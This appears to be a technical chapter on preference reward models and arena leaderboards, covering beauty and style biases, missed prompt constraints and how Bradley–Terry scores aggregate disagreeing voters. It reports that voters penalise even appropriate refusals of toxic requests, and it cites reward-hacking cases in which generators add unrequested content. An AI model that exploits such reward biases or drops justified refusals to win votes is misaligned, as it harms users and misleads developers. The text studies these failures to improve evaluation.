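A preference for conventional beauty does most harm when the user has asked for something else. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) took 300 ordinary image captions and had an AI model rewrite each one to request qualities usually treated as faults, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. They generated one picture from each original caption and one from its rewrite. A large AI judge, whose ratings agreed closely with people's, decided which picture better fitted the rewritten caption. Each reward model then scored both pictures against that same caption.

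HPSv3 scored the right picture higher 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and PickScore did so 85% of the time. The table shows these results beside those for attractive faces. HPSv2.1 is HPSv3's predecessor, and MPS is another reward model trained on human comparisons.

| Reward model | Correlation of reward with edited attractiveness (Mannering and colleagues) | Right choice when the prompt asked for "faults" (Guo and colleagues) |
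|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.64 | 85% |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 76% |
| MPS | 0.49 | 71% |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 57% |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 38% |

PickScore strongly favours attractive faces when the caption is only "a photo of a face", yet it usually accepts an ugly picture when the prompt asks for one. Its voters wrote their own prompts, so someone who wanted a blurred photograph could vote for the blurred one. HPSv3's recruited annotators had to reach 80% agreement with professional artists, and its developers kept only pairs on which annotators agreed with more than 95% confidence. Guo and colleagues point out that this filter discards the disagreements that would reveal unusual tastes.

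That explanation is plausible but untested, since the two models also use different networks. Training on preferences does seem to cause some of the errors. CLIP-L and BLIP-L, two image–text matching models with no such training, made the right choice 91% and 97% of the time, so recognising the requested faults was not the difficulty. Arena's voters, like PickScore's, write their own prompts, so PickScore is the better guide to Arena's image reward model, but neither study tested that model.

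In a narrower test on emotion, Guo and colleagues generated happy faces, then edited them to look angry, afraid or sad while trying to leave everything else unchanged. Given a prompt that described the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the matching face higher than the happy one in 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. ImageReward did better, with 55%, 49% and 77%.

HPSv3 also gave lower scores to real photographs with deliberate blur, grain or extreme exposure. The researchers compared 2,928 of these photographs with clean AI-generated pictures of the same content, using a prompt that asked for the photograph's style. The clean pictures scored 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 15.

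The researchers also report low scores for famous art. HPSv3 gives Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while polished AI pictures often get 10 to 15. This evidence is weaker than the photograph test because rewards for different prompts are not comparable. The photograph test scores both pictures against the same prompt.

A developer could argue that a model should produce attractive pictures by default because most people want them. Guo and colleagues accept this as reasonable, but they object to a reward that overrides an explicit request, and their experiments test that case.

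### Length and formatting in chatbot votes

Voters in chatbot arenas can reward an answer's length and layout as well as its content. In *Does style matter?* (August 2024), LMSYS, the group that ran Chatbot Arena, asked why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high on the site and Claude so low. It introduced style control, a method that adjusts for length and formatting, and found that the adjustment changed the ranking.

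Style control adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula, much as Arena later did for the position of an answer on the screen:

log-odds that A beats B = s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature: length, list items, headings or bold text. Each γ is a coefficient that shows how far that difference moves the vote. To calculate z, the operators start with

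(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B).

For answers of 300 and 100 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), the difference in length divided by the total length is 200/400, or 0.5. Answers of 600 and 200 tokens also give 0.5, because the result depends on the ratio of the lengths, not the absolute difference. The operators then rescale the values so that one unit is one standard deviation across all battles.

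*RSI Arena* provides newer estimates. In that project, ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and visitors voted on the results in two rounds in October 2026. The table gives the coefficients, with 95% intervals for the new ones.

| Feature | Arena, 2024 | *RSI Arena*, first round | *RSI Arena*, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
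| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headings | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

Suppose two models have equal ratings and format their answers the same way, but one answer is one standard deviation longer. Arena's 2024 coefficient implies that the longer answer should win 56% of votes, equivalent to a 43-point rating advantage. The estimate from the second round of *RSI Arena* implies 60%, or 68 points. Length had by far the largest effect in 2024, but lists now appear to matter too.

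The newer estimates come from only 795 and 1,096 votes. Long answers tend to contain more lists and bold text, so a small sample cannot reliably separate the effects of the three. That may be why bold text seemed to matter in the first round but not in the second.

Length appears to matter even more in the raw votes. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. That share was 57% when the two answers were similar in length and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. Part of this advantage arises because the better chatbots also wrote longer answers, which the formula's ratings take into account. Style control reduced the spread between the ten chatbots from 365 points to 208.

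*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) added the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment to the list of features. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes an arena that also controls for how long an answer takes to load.

Style control adjusts a leaderboard but leaves the votes unchanged. The usual training loss for a reward model has no style terms, so the network can learn to reward length and formatting. *From Lists to Emojis* (2025) found that preference models favour lists, links, bold text and emojis, and that biasing less than 1% of the training data was enough to create a significant bias. A policy trained against the reward model can then exploit that bias.

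### Features recovered from the votes

Style control measures only the features that someone has thought to list. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a way to find features automatically. It has three steps:

1. Convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's list from the other's. Train a small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe each difference using only about 4 of 32 possible features.
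2. Show a language model several pairs in which a feature is strong and ask it to describe the feature in words. Discard descriptions that fail a check on other pairs.
3. Estimate how each remaining feature changes the predicted win rate, holding the difference in length constant.

The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so the results concern more subjective conversations. On votes from LMArena, an answer with headings, lists and bold text had a predicted win rate 19 percentage points higher. Refusing the user's request had the largest effect, lowering the predicted win rate by 31 points. Avoiding sexual or intimate descriptions lowered it by 14 points.

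Users have good reason to vote against needlessly cautious refusals, but they also vote against appropriate ones. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, Movva and colleagues found chatbots correctly refusing toxic requests while their rivals often produced unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the rival. Annotators for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset had the opposite preference and marked down answers that complied with violent or illegal requests.

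A reward model learns this preference from the votes. Movva and colleagues trained one on arena data, and it scored 8.9% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. They then reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on the rest of the benchmark.

Across seven datasets, the 32 features accounted for about two-thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. Their descriptions also seem to match many of the reasons people have in mind. In a dataset where annotators had explained their choices, 60% of the explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair being compared, against 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

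### Is style a bias or part of what people want?

A preference for style is most clearly a bias when the style hides mistakes. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) asked crowd workers, experts and AI judges to rate deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. A voter who wants the truth but prefers a long, wrong answer because it looks thorough has made a mistake by their own standards. Rating qualities such as accuracy separately, as Wu and Aji proposed, significantly improved the AI judges' evaluations but not the crowd workers', perhaps because the workers had not noticed the errors.

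In a Manning book on training models from human feedback, Nathan Lambert argues that style is a lasting source of value, which is why a retelling of familiar history can become a bestseller, and that style is closely tied to the information itself. If training makes a chatbot more fun to use, its users benefit. The argument is even stronger for images, since appearance is often most of what the user wanted.

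Both positions can be right about different votes, though the votes look the same in the data. Someone who chooses a recipe with numbered steps because it is easier to cook from would probably stand by that choice, but someone who chooses a neat list of false claims would probably change their mind after checking the claims.

A regression can show how strongly a feature correlates with votes when the other features in the formula are held constant, but not whether the feature caused the votes. Suppose people ask how to fix a leaking tap, and voters care only about whether the answer tells them to turn off the water first. If longer answers include that step more often, length will get a positive coefficient even though it didn't influence the votes. Style control will then lower the scores of chatbots whose longer answers were more useful.

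The people who run these regressions recognise the problem. Arena says that deciding which factors distort a comparison (confounders) is partly a matter of interpretation. In its post on sentiment control, it also warns that answers with a positive tone may simply be better. Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure their features cause people's choices, but that a model can learn a feature whether or not it causes them.

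In the first round of *RSI Arena*, one chatbot's median answer had only 61 tokens, and the chatbot was rated 207 points below NVIDIA's own, even with style control. After its agent retrained it, the median rose to 508 tokens and the gap shrank to 35 points. Style control should have removed the benefit of length alone, so either the longer answers contained more of what people wanted or the correction was too small. It is impossible to tell from the votes which explanation is right.

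Researchers could settle more with an experiment in which randomly chosen voters see versions of one answer with and without lists. If the wording stayed the same, any difference in votes would come from the formatting. But even a perfect experiment would show only what makes people vote for an answer. The refusal votes may well express what those users wanted, and a developer can still have good reasons not to train a chatbot on them.

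Whether a leaderboard should use style control depends on what the reader needs to know. In the second round of *RSI Arena*, style control moved NVIDIA's chatbot from 93 points above the one trained by GPT-6 Astra to 7 points below it. A company that wants to know which chatbot visitors would choose should use the rating without style control. The style-controlled rating estimates which chatbot would win if both wrote answers of similar length and layout.

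## Why do these models miss instructions and constraints?

Researchers can measure how much voters favor pictures that follow the prompt by checking each requirement separately and comparing the results with the votes.

### Arena-T2I Hard

Ban and colleagues built the Arena-T2I Hard benchmark to make this check on difficult prompts. They hand-picked 310 prompts that people submitted to Arena's image site between January and March 2026, choosing the longest ones with the most separate requirements. The average prompt is about 430 words long. One prompt is for a full-body portrait of a young woman with burgundy hair, two pupils in each eye, a tattoo with specified wording on her right collarbone, a silver cross earring in her left ear and dozens of other details.

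A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, breaks each prompt into yes/no questions, about 30 on average and 74 for the portrait. An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, then answers them from the picture. The score is the share of "yes" answers.

Some questions depend on others. For the bicycle prompt, if the judge finds no bicycle, every question about it, including the one about its colour, counts as "no". Without this rule, the judge might answer "yes" to the colour question because something else in the picture is red. Under the rule, a picture that lacks an object also loses the points for that object's colour, position and other details.

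| System | Score on Arena-T2I Hard | Public Arena rank | Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.855 | 3 | 1244 |
| Grok Imagine | 0.849 | 8 | 1170 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 0.796 | 4 | 1242 |
| Recraft V4 | 0.787 | 29 | 1109 |
| Wan 2.6 | 0.768 | 21 | 1132 |
| nano-banana | 0.768 | 14 | 1152 |
| GPT Image 1 | 0.722 | 27 | 1115 |
| Imagen 4 Ultra | 0.680 | 17 | 1148 |
| Imagen 4 | 0.659 | 22 | 1130 |
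| Hunyuan Image 3.0 | 0.609 | 15 | 1151 |
| Ideogram 3 | 0.523 | 42 | 1049 |

Even the top system missed about 17 of the 74 requirements in the portrait, including the double pupils and the exact wording of the tattoo.

The scores seem fairly reliable. On 1,810 questions about pictures from an older generator, Gemini 3 Flash matched a human annotator 93.0% of the time. When GPT-5.4 wrote a new set of questions for the same prompts, every system's score fell by 0.05 to 0.09, but none moved more than one place in the ranking. The same Google model judged both sets of questions, and Google also makes the top system, so a check with another company's judge would be useful.

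### Does a high Arena rank predict faithfulness?

Ban and colleagues conclude that a high public ranking does not predict faithfulness. Their clearest examples are Recraft V4, which ranks 29th on the public leaderboard but 4th of 11 for faithfulness, and Hunyuan Image 3.0, which ranks 15th on the leaderboard but 10th for faithfulness.

Two striking cases can't show how closely Arena rank and faithfulness rank are related, and the paper does not calculate a correlation between them. Its published figures give a rank correlation of about 0.65, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 an identical order. With only 11 systems, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Arena rank is therefore an imperfect guide to faithfulness, but saying it "fails to predict" faithfulness is too strong.

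Most of the agreement between the two rankings comes from the top and bottom. The same three systems lead both, and Ideogram 3 is last in both. The seven systems in between are within 43 Arena points of each other, which means the highest-rated should beat the lowest-rated in about 56% of votes. Among these seven, the rank correlation is about −0.3, so the leaderboard is not a useful guide to which are more faithful.

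The loose relationship does not seem to depend on extreme prompts. The prompts here are about four times as long as a typical prompt from the same site, and few voters ever have thirty requirements to check. The researchers also scored the 11 systems on DSG and DPG-Bench, two older benchmarks with simpler prompts, and the same calculation gives correlations of about 0.62 and 0.68. These two figures rest on small differences between systems, since nearly all of them score above 0.9 on both benchmarks.

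Even a strong correlation would not show that voters reward faithfulness. A company with more data and better engineers may produce a generator that makes prettier pictures and also follows prompts better, so voters could judge on looks alone and still rank the more faithful generators near the top. When a developer uses the reward model to train a generator, though, both pictures come from that generator. The reward model then can't rely on differences in overall ability between generators and has to detect the missing earring itself.

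A reward model can miss instructions and constraints because voters ignored them, because the training pairs contain too little evidence about them, or because the network did not learn from the evidence it had.

### Voters who do not check, or do not care

To check the portrait properly, a voter would have to look for 74 details in each of two pictures. Arena does not ask its volunteers to do this, and a voter who prefers one picture at first glance has little reason to spend the time.

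The evidence of the problem is better for text. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) collected overall scores for chatbot answers along with ratings of ten types of error, then used a regression to estimate how much each type affected the overall score. Refusals lowered the overall score the most. Factual errors and inconsistencies also lowered it, but far less.

Asking annotators to look for particular errors helps less than one might expect. In the same study, some annotators received an answer that the model had written for a different question. Such an answer should lose marks for relevance, but not for qualities unrelated to the question, such as fluency. Annotators had trouble judging these separately. The researchers suggest that once annotators decide an answer is bad, they may think it more likely to contain other errors.

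A site could separate oversights from deliberate choices by telling voters about the green door after they vote and asking whether they want to change their votes.

### Too few votes turn on any one requirement

Even if voters were careful, a reward model would learn about a requirement only from pairs in which one picture met it and the other did not. Ban and colleagues say in their paper on Arena's image reward model that the preference reward largely misses properties that are "sparse or weakly represented in pairwise votes".

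An invented example shows how easily a developer could overlook this. Suppose the two pictures differ in whether they obey the prompt in 10% of pairs. On those pairs the reward model guesses, so it is right 50% of the time. On all other pairs it is right 70% of the time. Its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50% = 68%.

A model that checks the prompt and is right 70% of the time on every pair would score only two points higher than one that ignores the prompt. PickScore's accuracy of about 70% comes from a test with 500 votes, which has a standard error of about two points. A test of that size could not reliably distinguish the two models.

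The training signal for learning the difference is just as small. A well-calibrated network that guesses on 10% of pairs has an average training loss of 0.619, compared with 0.611 if it predicted those pairs as well as the rest. Learning what makes pictures attractive lowers the loss about nine times as much, because it improves predictions on the other 90%.

The problem gets much worse when a developer uses the reward to train a generator. The pictures then resemble each other in style, so a larger share of comparisons may depend on what the pictures include. If that share rises to half, the same reward model is right only 60% of the time.

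For real arena prompts, 10% is too low if it covers every kind of requirement. The prompts that Ban and colleagues sampled for training have a median of 17 yes/no questions about faithfulness. If each picture has an independent 5% chance of failing each question, the two pictures will differ on at least one question in about 82% of pairs, so evidence about faithfulness in general is common. But each vote gives only one bit of information about all 17 requirements, the lighting, the composition and the face combined. A missing earring rarely decides a vote, so its effect is hard to separate from everything else.

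The 10% figure could easily be too high for requirements that exclude something, such as "no people" or "plain white background". Ban and colleagues' checklists for the same 10,000 training prompts contain 182,000 questions about requested content but only 26,000 about things that should not be there.

A reward model's accuracy also depends heavily on the votes used to test it. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that HPSv3 was right 74.0% of the time on its own test set but only 59.4% of the time on Multimodal RewardBench 2. Gemini 3 Flash, comparing each pair of pictures directly, scored 65.6% and 70.8% on the same two sets. HPSv3 predicted its own annotators' choices better than Gemini did, but much of what it had learned did not carry over to other prompts and pictures. Missed instructions may explain part of the drop, though the two sets differ in many other ways.

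### Networks that cannot tell two pictures apart

PickScore's design also contributes, because it processes the prompt and the picture separately and cannot go back to the picture to check whether a cat is on a chair or under it. Ban and colleagues say PickScore tends to measure appeal more than fine detail, which they blame on the design's "limited compositional reasoning" and the open-ended votes. Composition here means combining parts correctly, so that a red cat on a blue chair does not become a blue cat on a red chair.

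Larger vision-language models can examine the prompt and the picture together, but that has not solved the problem. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* tested popular reward models on composition, spatial relations and counting, and found them unreliable at all three. The researchers also took the vision-language model that HPSv3 was built on, asked it whether each picture was a good image of the caption, and used the probability of "yes" as the reward. This did better than HPSv3. Training on human preferences had apparently weakened the model's ability to check a picture against its caption, which fits Guo and colleagues' finding that models without such training were better at recognising deliberately requested faults.

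Arena's image reward model is probably not limited by visual perception in the same way. It was trained from Qwen3.6-27B, which Ban and colleagues also use as the judge that answers their checklist questions. In their tests, its predecessor, Qwen3.5-27B, answered 91.9% of such questions correctly. The network can therefore probably detect a missing earring when a question asks about it, but the Bradley–Terry loss does little to train it to account for the earring in a single score for the whole picture.

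Reward models trained on human choices can miss visible defects that most people would object to. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) uses 202 pairs of pictures in which one has an obvious defect, such as a warped object, and the other does not. HPS gave the clean picture the higher score in 53% of pairs, little better than guessing. ImageReward did so in 68%, with ties counting as half. Both models are older and smaller than Arena's.

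### Why similar outputs teach the network less

The Bradley–Terry loss adds a difficulty of its own, which Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, worked out mathematically. Let h be the list of numbers that the network passes to its final linear layer for an output. The gradient of the loss for one vote, which determines how strongly that vote changes the layer's weights, has size

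(1 − σ(gap)) × ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖.

The gradient depends on both 1 − σ(gap), the probability that the model assigned to the wrong result, and the distance between the model's representations of the two responses. When those representations are nearly the same, the model learns little from the comparison, even when it assigned a high probability to the wrong result.

Suppose the network gave the actual loser a 69% chance of winning in each of two votes. In the first vote, the bicycle pictures have different styles and layouts, and their lists are 10 units apart. In the second, the pictures are almost identical except that one contains a passer-by, and their lists are 1 unit apart. The gradient is 6.9 for the first vote and 0.69 for the second, so the second has a tenth of the influence even though it is the clearer evidence about the "no people" instruction.

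For the network's earlier layers, Xie and colleagues derived an upper limit on the gradient that gets smaller as the distance does, in the same way. They also measured gradients on pairs of chatbot answers and found that, among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, the gradient grew with distance.

They propose dividing each pair's loss by this distance, relative to a running average, so that close pairs count for more. This makes sense when the data is carefully checked, because two nearly identical answers may differ in one decisive mistake. It is riskier with arena votes, because a voter may click at random when two pictures look almost the same, and the correction would give that click more weight.

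### Missing content and unwanted additions

A picture can fail a prompt by leaving out something requested, such as a door, or by adding something unwanted, such as a passer-by. Ban and colleagues use separate checklists for these two kinds of failure in their work on Arena's reward model.

Missing content is easier to check than extra content, because the prompt mentions it. The model that writes the questions for Arena-T2I Hard has instructions to ask only about what the prompt mentions or implies. An extra passer-by therefore doesn't lower a picture's score unless the prompt rules people out, so the scores of 0.523 to 0.855 mostly reflect missing or incorrect content.

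Whether an addition is a mistake depends on what the user wanted. For "a country road in an Impressionist style", Ban and colleagues regard adding a woman or some flowers as a legitimate creative choice. In a minimalist image, the same flowers could spoil the simplicity, even though the prompt doesn't explicitly exclude them. The researchers had a language model label prompts as strict, neutral or open, then labelled 400 themselves without seeing its answers. They agreed with it on 77.8% of prompts, and on 89.5% when the only question was whether a prompt was strict. If careful readers disagree with the model about whether a prompt is strict in roughly one case in ten, arena votes will be a noisy guide to that too.

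Image generators often add what the user has forbidden. *NegT2IBench* (2026) tested eleven image-generation models and configurations on 4,800 prompts, producing 211,200 images. Some prompts required an object but ruled out one of its attributes or its relation to another object. Of the statements that the images got wrong, 41.5% were prohibitions, meaning that the image showed what the prompt had excluded. The benchmark doesn't test reward models, but it shows that there are many errors that a reward able to detect forbidden content could correct.

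Additions can also make a picture more appealing, so a preference reward may favour them. Kao and colleagues describe a prompt for only a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. After 500 steps of training on HPSv3's score, the generator added an unrequested person, and HPSv3 still gave the picture a high score. This is a single example, but it fits the evidence that several reward models favour attractive faces.

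### Precise instructions and facts in text

Text allows a stricter test because a program can check some instructions exactly. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) adds a precise instruction, such as "Answer without the letter u", to each of 160 questions that real users had asked chatbots. It pairs each question with one answer that obeys the instruction and three that do not, as verified by a program. The researchers also confirmed by hand that complying had not made the answer worse in other ways. The reward model passes if it scores the compliant answer highest, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

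The benchmark tests factual correctness with 475 questions. Some of the wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, and others came from models told to make subtle errors. Two language models independently judged each answer, and the benchmark includes only answers on which both agreed. It also tests whether a reward model prefers answers that stay on topic.

The first three rows of the table are dedicated reward models, and the last two are general AI judges.

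| Model | Precise instructions | Factual correctness | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3% | 84.6% | 98.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 41.9% | 81.3% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 40.3% | 73.7% | 93.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% | 75.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.9% | 82.7% | 86.2% |

All five score lowest on precise instructions, where most of the other leading reward models in the benchmark score between 35% and 50%. The good reward models do better on factual correctness, choosing the accurate answer about three-quarters of the time or more, although some of the errors were planted deliberately, which may make the accurate answer easier to pick out.

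These reward models were trained on curated mixtures of comparisons, not on arena votes alone. Their scores are therefore better evidence of what such models can learn than of what arena voters notice. Malik and colleagues found that one mixture worked better than another for factual correctness.

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) brings the test closer to how developers train chatbots. It has 842 sets of instructions with about five constraints each, and the same chatbot wrote all the answers to any given set. This removes most of the style differences that could help a reward model guess which answer is better. One answer counts as better than another only if it meets every constraint the other meets and at least one more. Annotators then discarded pairs whose answers differed a lot in style or writing quality.

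The table shows how well each model's ranking matched the correct one, measured by Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for guessing. A model given a checklist judges each constraint separately. Otherwise it judges the answers as a whole, which is all that dedicated reward models can do.

| Model | Whole answers | With a checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.513 | 0.572 |
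| GPT-5 mini | 0.456 | 0.519 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.129 | 0.285 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.054 | 0.238 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.133 | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 0.124 | – |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.133 means ordering about 57% of pairs correctly, and 0.513 means about 76%. The other three dedicated Bradley–Terry-style models scored between 0.040 and 0.081. People using the checklist reached 0.755, and the best AI judge, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 0.609.

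The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't explain all of these failures. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a general model of the same size as the larger reward model in the table, did even worse when judging whole answers. Gemini 3 Flash seems to do better than the rest mostly because it is more capable. However, the checklist helped every general model in the table, especially the weaker ones. Reward models and chatbots can both easily miss individual constraints when they judge a whole answer at once.

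The best reward model did much better on *RewardBench 2* than on the test by Wen and colleagues. One likely reason is that *RewardBench 2* adds a single, conspicuous instruction to each question, while answers in theirs can fail any of several constraints. They also found that ranking gets harder as the answers get better, so a reward model may become less useful for judging whether answers follow instructions as the chatbot improves.

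Xie and colleagues trained a small reward model, based on Gemma 2B, with and without their correction for similar outputs. The correction raised its score on the precise-instruction questions in *RewardBench 2* from 23.75%, no better than guessing, to 31.87%, a gain of only 13 questions out of 160. On the instruction-following part of another benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, the score went from 54.79 to 54.73. Small updates for similar answers may be part of why these models miss instructions, but correcting them did not come close to solving the problem.

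### Doesn't a vote already weigh what users care about?

One could object that nothing is missing, because the voter wrote the prompt and knows how much each detail matters. If they choose the picture with the green door, perhaps the colour of the door was never important. A checklist without this information gives the wording of a tattoo and the colour of the hair one point each, although the user may care about only one of them. On this view, Recraft V4's low public rank is correct because people like its pictures less, even though it follows instructions well.

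This argument is convincing for differences the voter noticed, but not for a misspelt name that a designer discovers only after printing the poster.

The argument also assumes that the reward model learns whatever weight the voters gave. Suppose the prompt said "no people" and voters picked the picture without a passer-by 90% of the time. If such pairs are rare, or the network represents the two pictures almost identically, the reward model may still rank them no better than chance. The reward would then lack the right weight even though the votes contained it. *RewardBench 2* shows that this can happen even without careless voters, since a program determines its correct answers and many reward models still choose the wrong one.

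Users also differ in how much they care about adherence. A surprise may please someone who wants an Impressionist road, but not someone who needs a product photograph on a white background. A reward model can in principle learn to weight adherence more heavily for the product photograph, because its input includes the prompt as well as the picture. But it needs enough votes on strict prompts in which the picture that followed the prompt more closely won.

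Ban and colleagues tested this more directly by having people compare pictures from two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, one trained on PickScore alone and one on PickScore plus a faithfulness checklist. People chose the version trained with the checklist 56.2% of the time. If PickScore already weighted faithfulness as heavily as people do, adding the checklist should not have made the pictures more popular. But PickScore's small network is weak at composition, so Arena's larger reward model may come closer to the right weight.

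## Can one score represent voters who disagree?

Some arena voters vote against any picture that ignores part of their prompt, while others forgive the mistake if the picture is beautiful. The Bradley–Terry formula gives each picture one score for both groups. This is safe only if votes follow certain patterns, which real votes often do not.

### What the formula assumes about voters

The formula assumes that voters differ only by chance. If the predicted share is 69%, each voter has a 69% chance of choosing the first picture. But 69% of people might always choose it while the other 31% never do. Votes on a single pair would look the same in both cases.

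The difference can show with three or more pictures, because the formula also assumes that log-odds add along a chain. Suppose half the voters strongly prefer A to B and B to C, with a score gap of 3 each time, and the other half click at random. A then beats B in 73% of votes, and B beats C equally often. Adding the log-odds gives a predicted 88% of votes for A over C, but the true share is only 75%, because the random half still splits evenly.

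Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that even if each group of voters follows the Bradley–Terry formula with its own scores, no single set of scores can in general reproduce the groups' combined votes.

### Three pictures and two groups of voters

Suppose voters carefully compare three pictures made from the same prompt. A follows the prompt, B is prettier but breaks a constraint, and C is poor. Among the voters, 60% rank the pictures B, A, C. The other 40% care about the constraint and rank them A, C, B.

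Suppose 60% of voters prefer response B to response A, everyone prefers A to C, and 60% prefer B to C. A wins 40% of its votes against B and 100% against C, an average of 70%. B averages 60% and C averages 20%. If each pair is equally common in the data, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are 1.55 for A, 1.24 for B and 0 for C. A gets the top score even though most voters prefer B to A.

| Pair | Actual share for the first picture | Share the fitted scores predict |
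|---|---|---|
| A against B | 40% | 58% |
| A against C | 100% | 82% |
| B against C | 60% | 78% |

If the site never shows C, only the votes between A and B remain, and B gets the higher score even though no voter has changed their mind about either picture. If the site draws the two pictures in each pair independently, A gets the highest score when C makes up more than a fifth of the draws, and B does when C is rarer.

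In this example the formula favours the picture that follows the prompt, but it has no general tendency to do so. Suppose instead that 60% of voters rank the pictures A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Most voters now prefer A, the picture that follows the prompt, but the formula puts B first.

### Why the score follows the average win rate

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this pattern is general. When the data omit something that affects votes, such as who is voting, the fitted scores rank the options by their average win rate against the alternatives. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count.

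In the table, the fitted scores predict the wrong win rate for every pair, but their predictions for A average 70%, which is A's actual average. The averages for B and C match too. Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss always produces this match, because if a picture won more often on average than its score predicted, raising the score would lower the loss. A higher score also means a higher predicted average, so the scores must rank the pictures in the same order as their average win rates.

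The proof assumes unlimited votes, equally common pairs and a reward that can take any value for any option. If some options appear more often than others, they count for more in the average. In an example from Shirali and colleagues with two equally large groups of voters and three options, raising the third option's share of the data from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two ranks higher. Collecting more votes in the same proportions would not change the result.

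*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes Arena's leaderboard as effectively using Borda scores, so adding or removing weak models could in principle change the order at the top. For a reward model, the alternatives are the pictures that the site's generators happened to make. A plain but correct picture will tend to score better if the training data contains many poor rivals like C.

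The Borda count ranks one option above another if every voter prefers it, but can rank it lower if only a majority does. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) defines a ranking as consistent with pairwise majorities if it puts one option above another exactly when more than half of voters do. In the three-picture example, that ranking is B, A, C, but the fitted scores give A, B, C.

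A reward model that is too simple can rank an option below one that every voter considers worse. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) examined rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the Bradley–Terry fit can make this error with such rewards. The proof uses two almost identical options, whose order depends on weights chosen to fit other comparisons. A large network that learns its own features is more flexible, so the risk is greater for small reward models than for Arena's.

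### What a vote leaves out

A vote records which option a person prefers but not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' votes. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms the students who need the money.

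A minority with strong feelings is not the only case in which the score departs from average benefit. Another of their examples has three options, a, b and c:

| Option | Benefit to each person | Average benefit | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for 40% | 6.0 | 60% |
| b | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 65% |
| c | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 25% |

Option a has the highest average benefit and wins 60% of votes against each of the others. Option b still gets the top score because it beats c in 90% of votes.

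No formula can fully solve this problem using the same votes. Suppose half the voters prefer B to A and the other half prefer A to B. If B is worth 3 points more than A to the first half and 1 point less to the second, B is better on average. If B is worth 1 point more to the first half and 3 points less to the second, A is better on average. The votes split evenly in both cases.

Voters who are sometimes inconsistent reveal a little more, because people choose more predictably when they care a lot. Gölz and colleagues analyse this case by assuming that each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own private scores. They measure a method's "distortion", which is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the method delivers. Suppose each person votes once, and someone with the strongest possible preference chooses their favourite 99.3% of the time. Every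 method then has a distortion of at least 2.5 for some population of voters. This is a worst case, and the distortion for real voters may be much lower.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the score ranks options correctly by average benefit if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. Ordinary random error can meet this condition, but a constraint that matters greatly to some people and not at all to others does not, because it affects only the pictures that break it.

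### How much do arena voters disagree?

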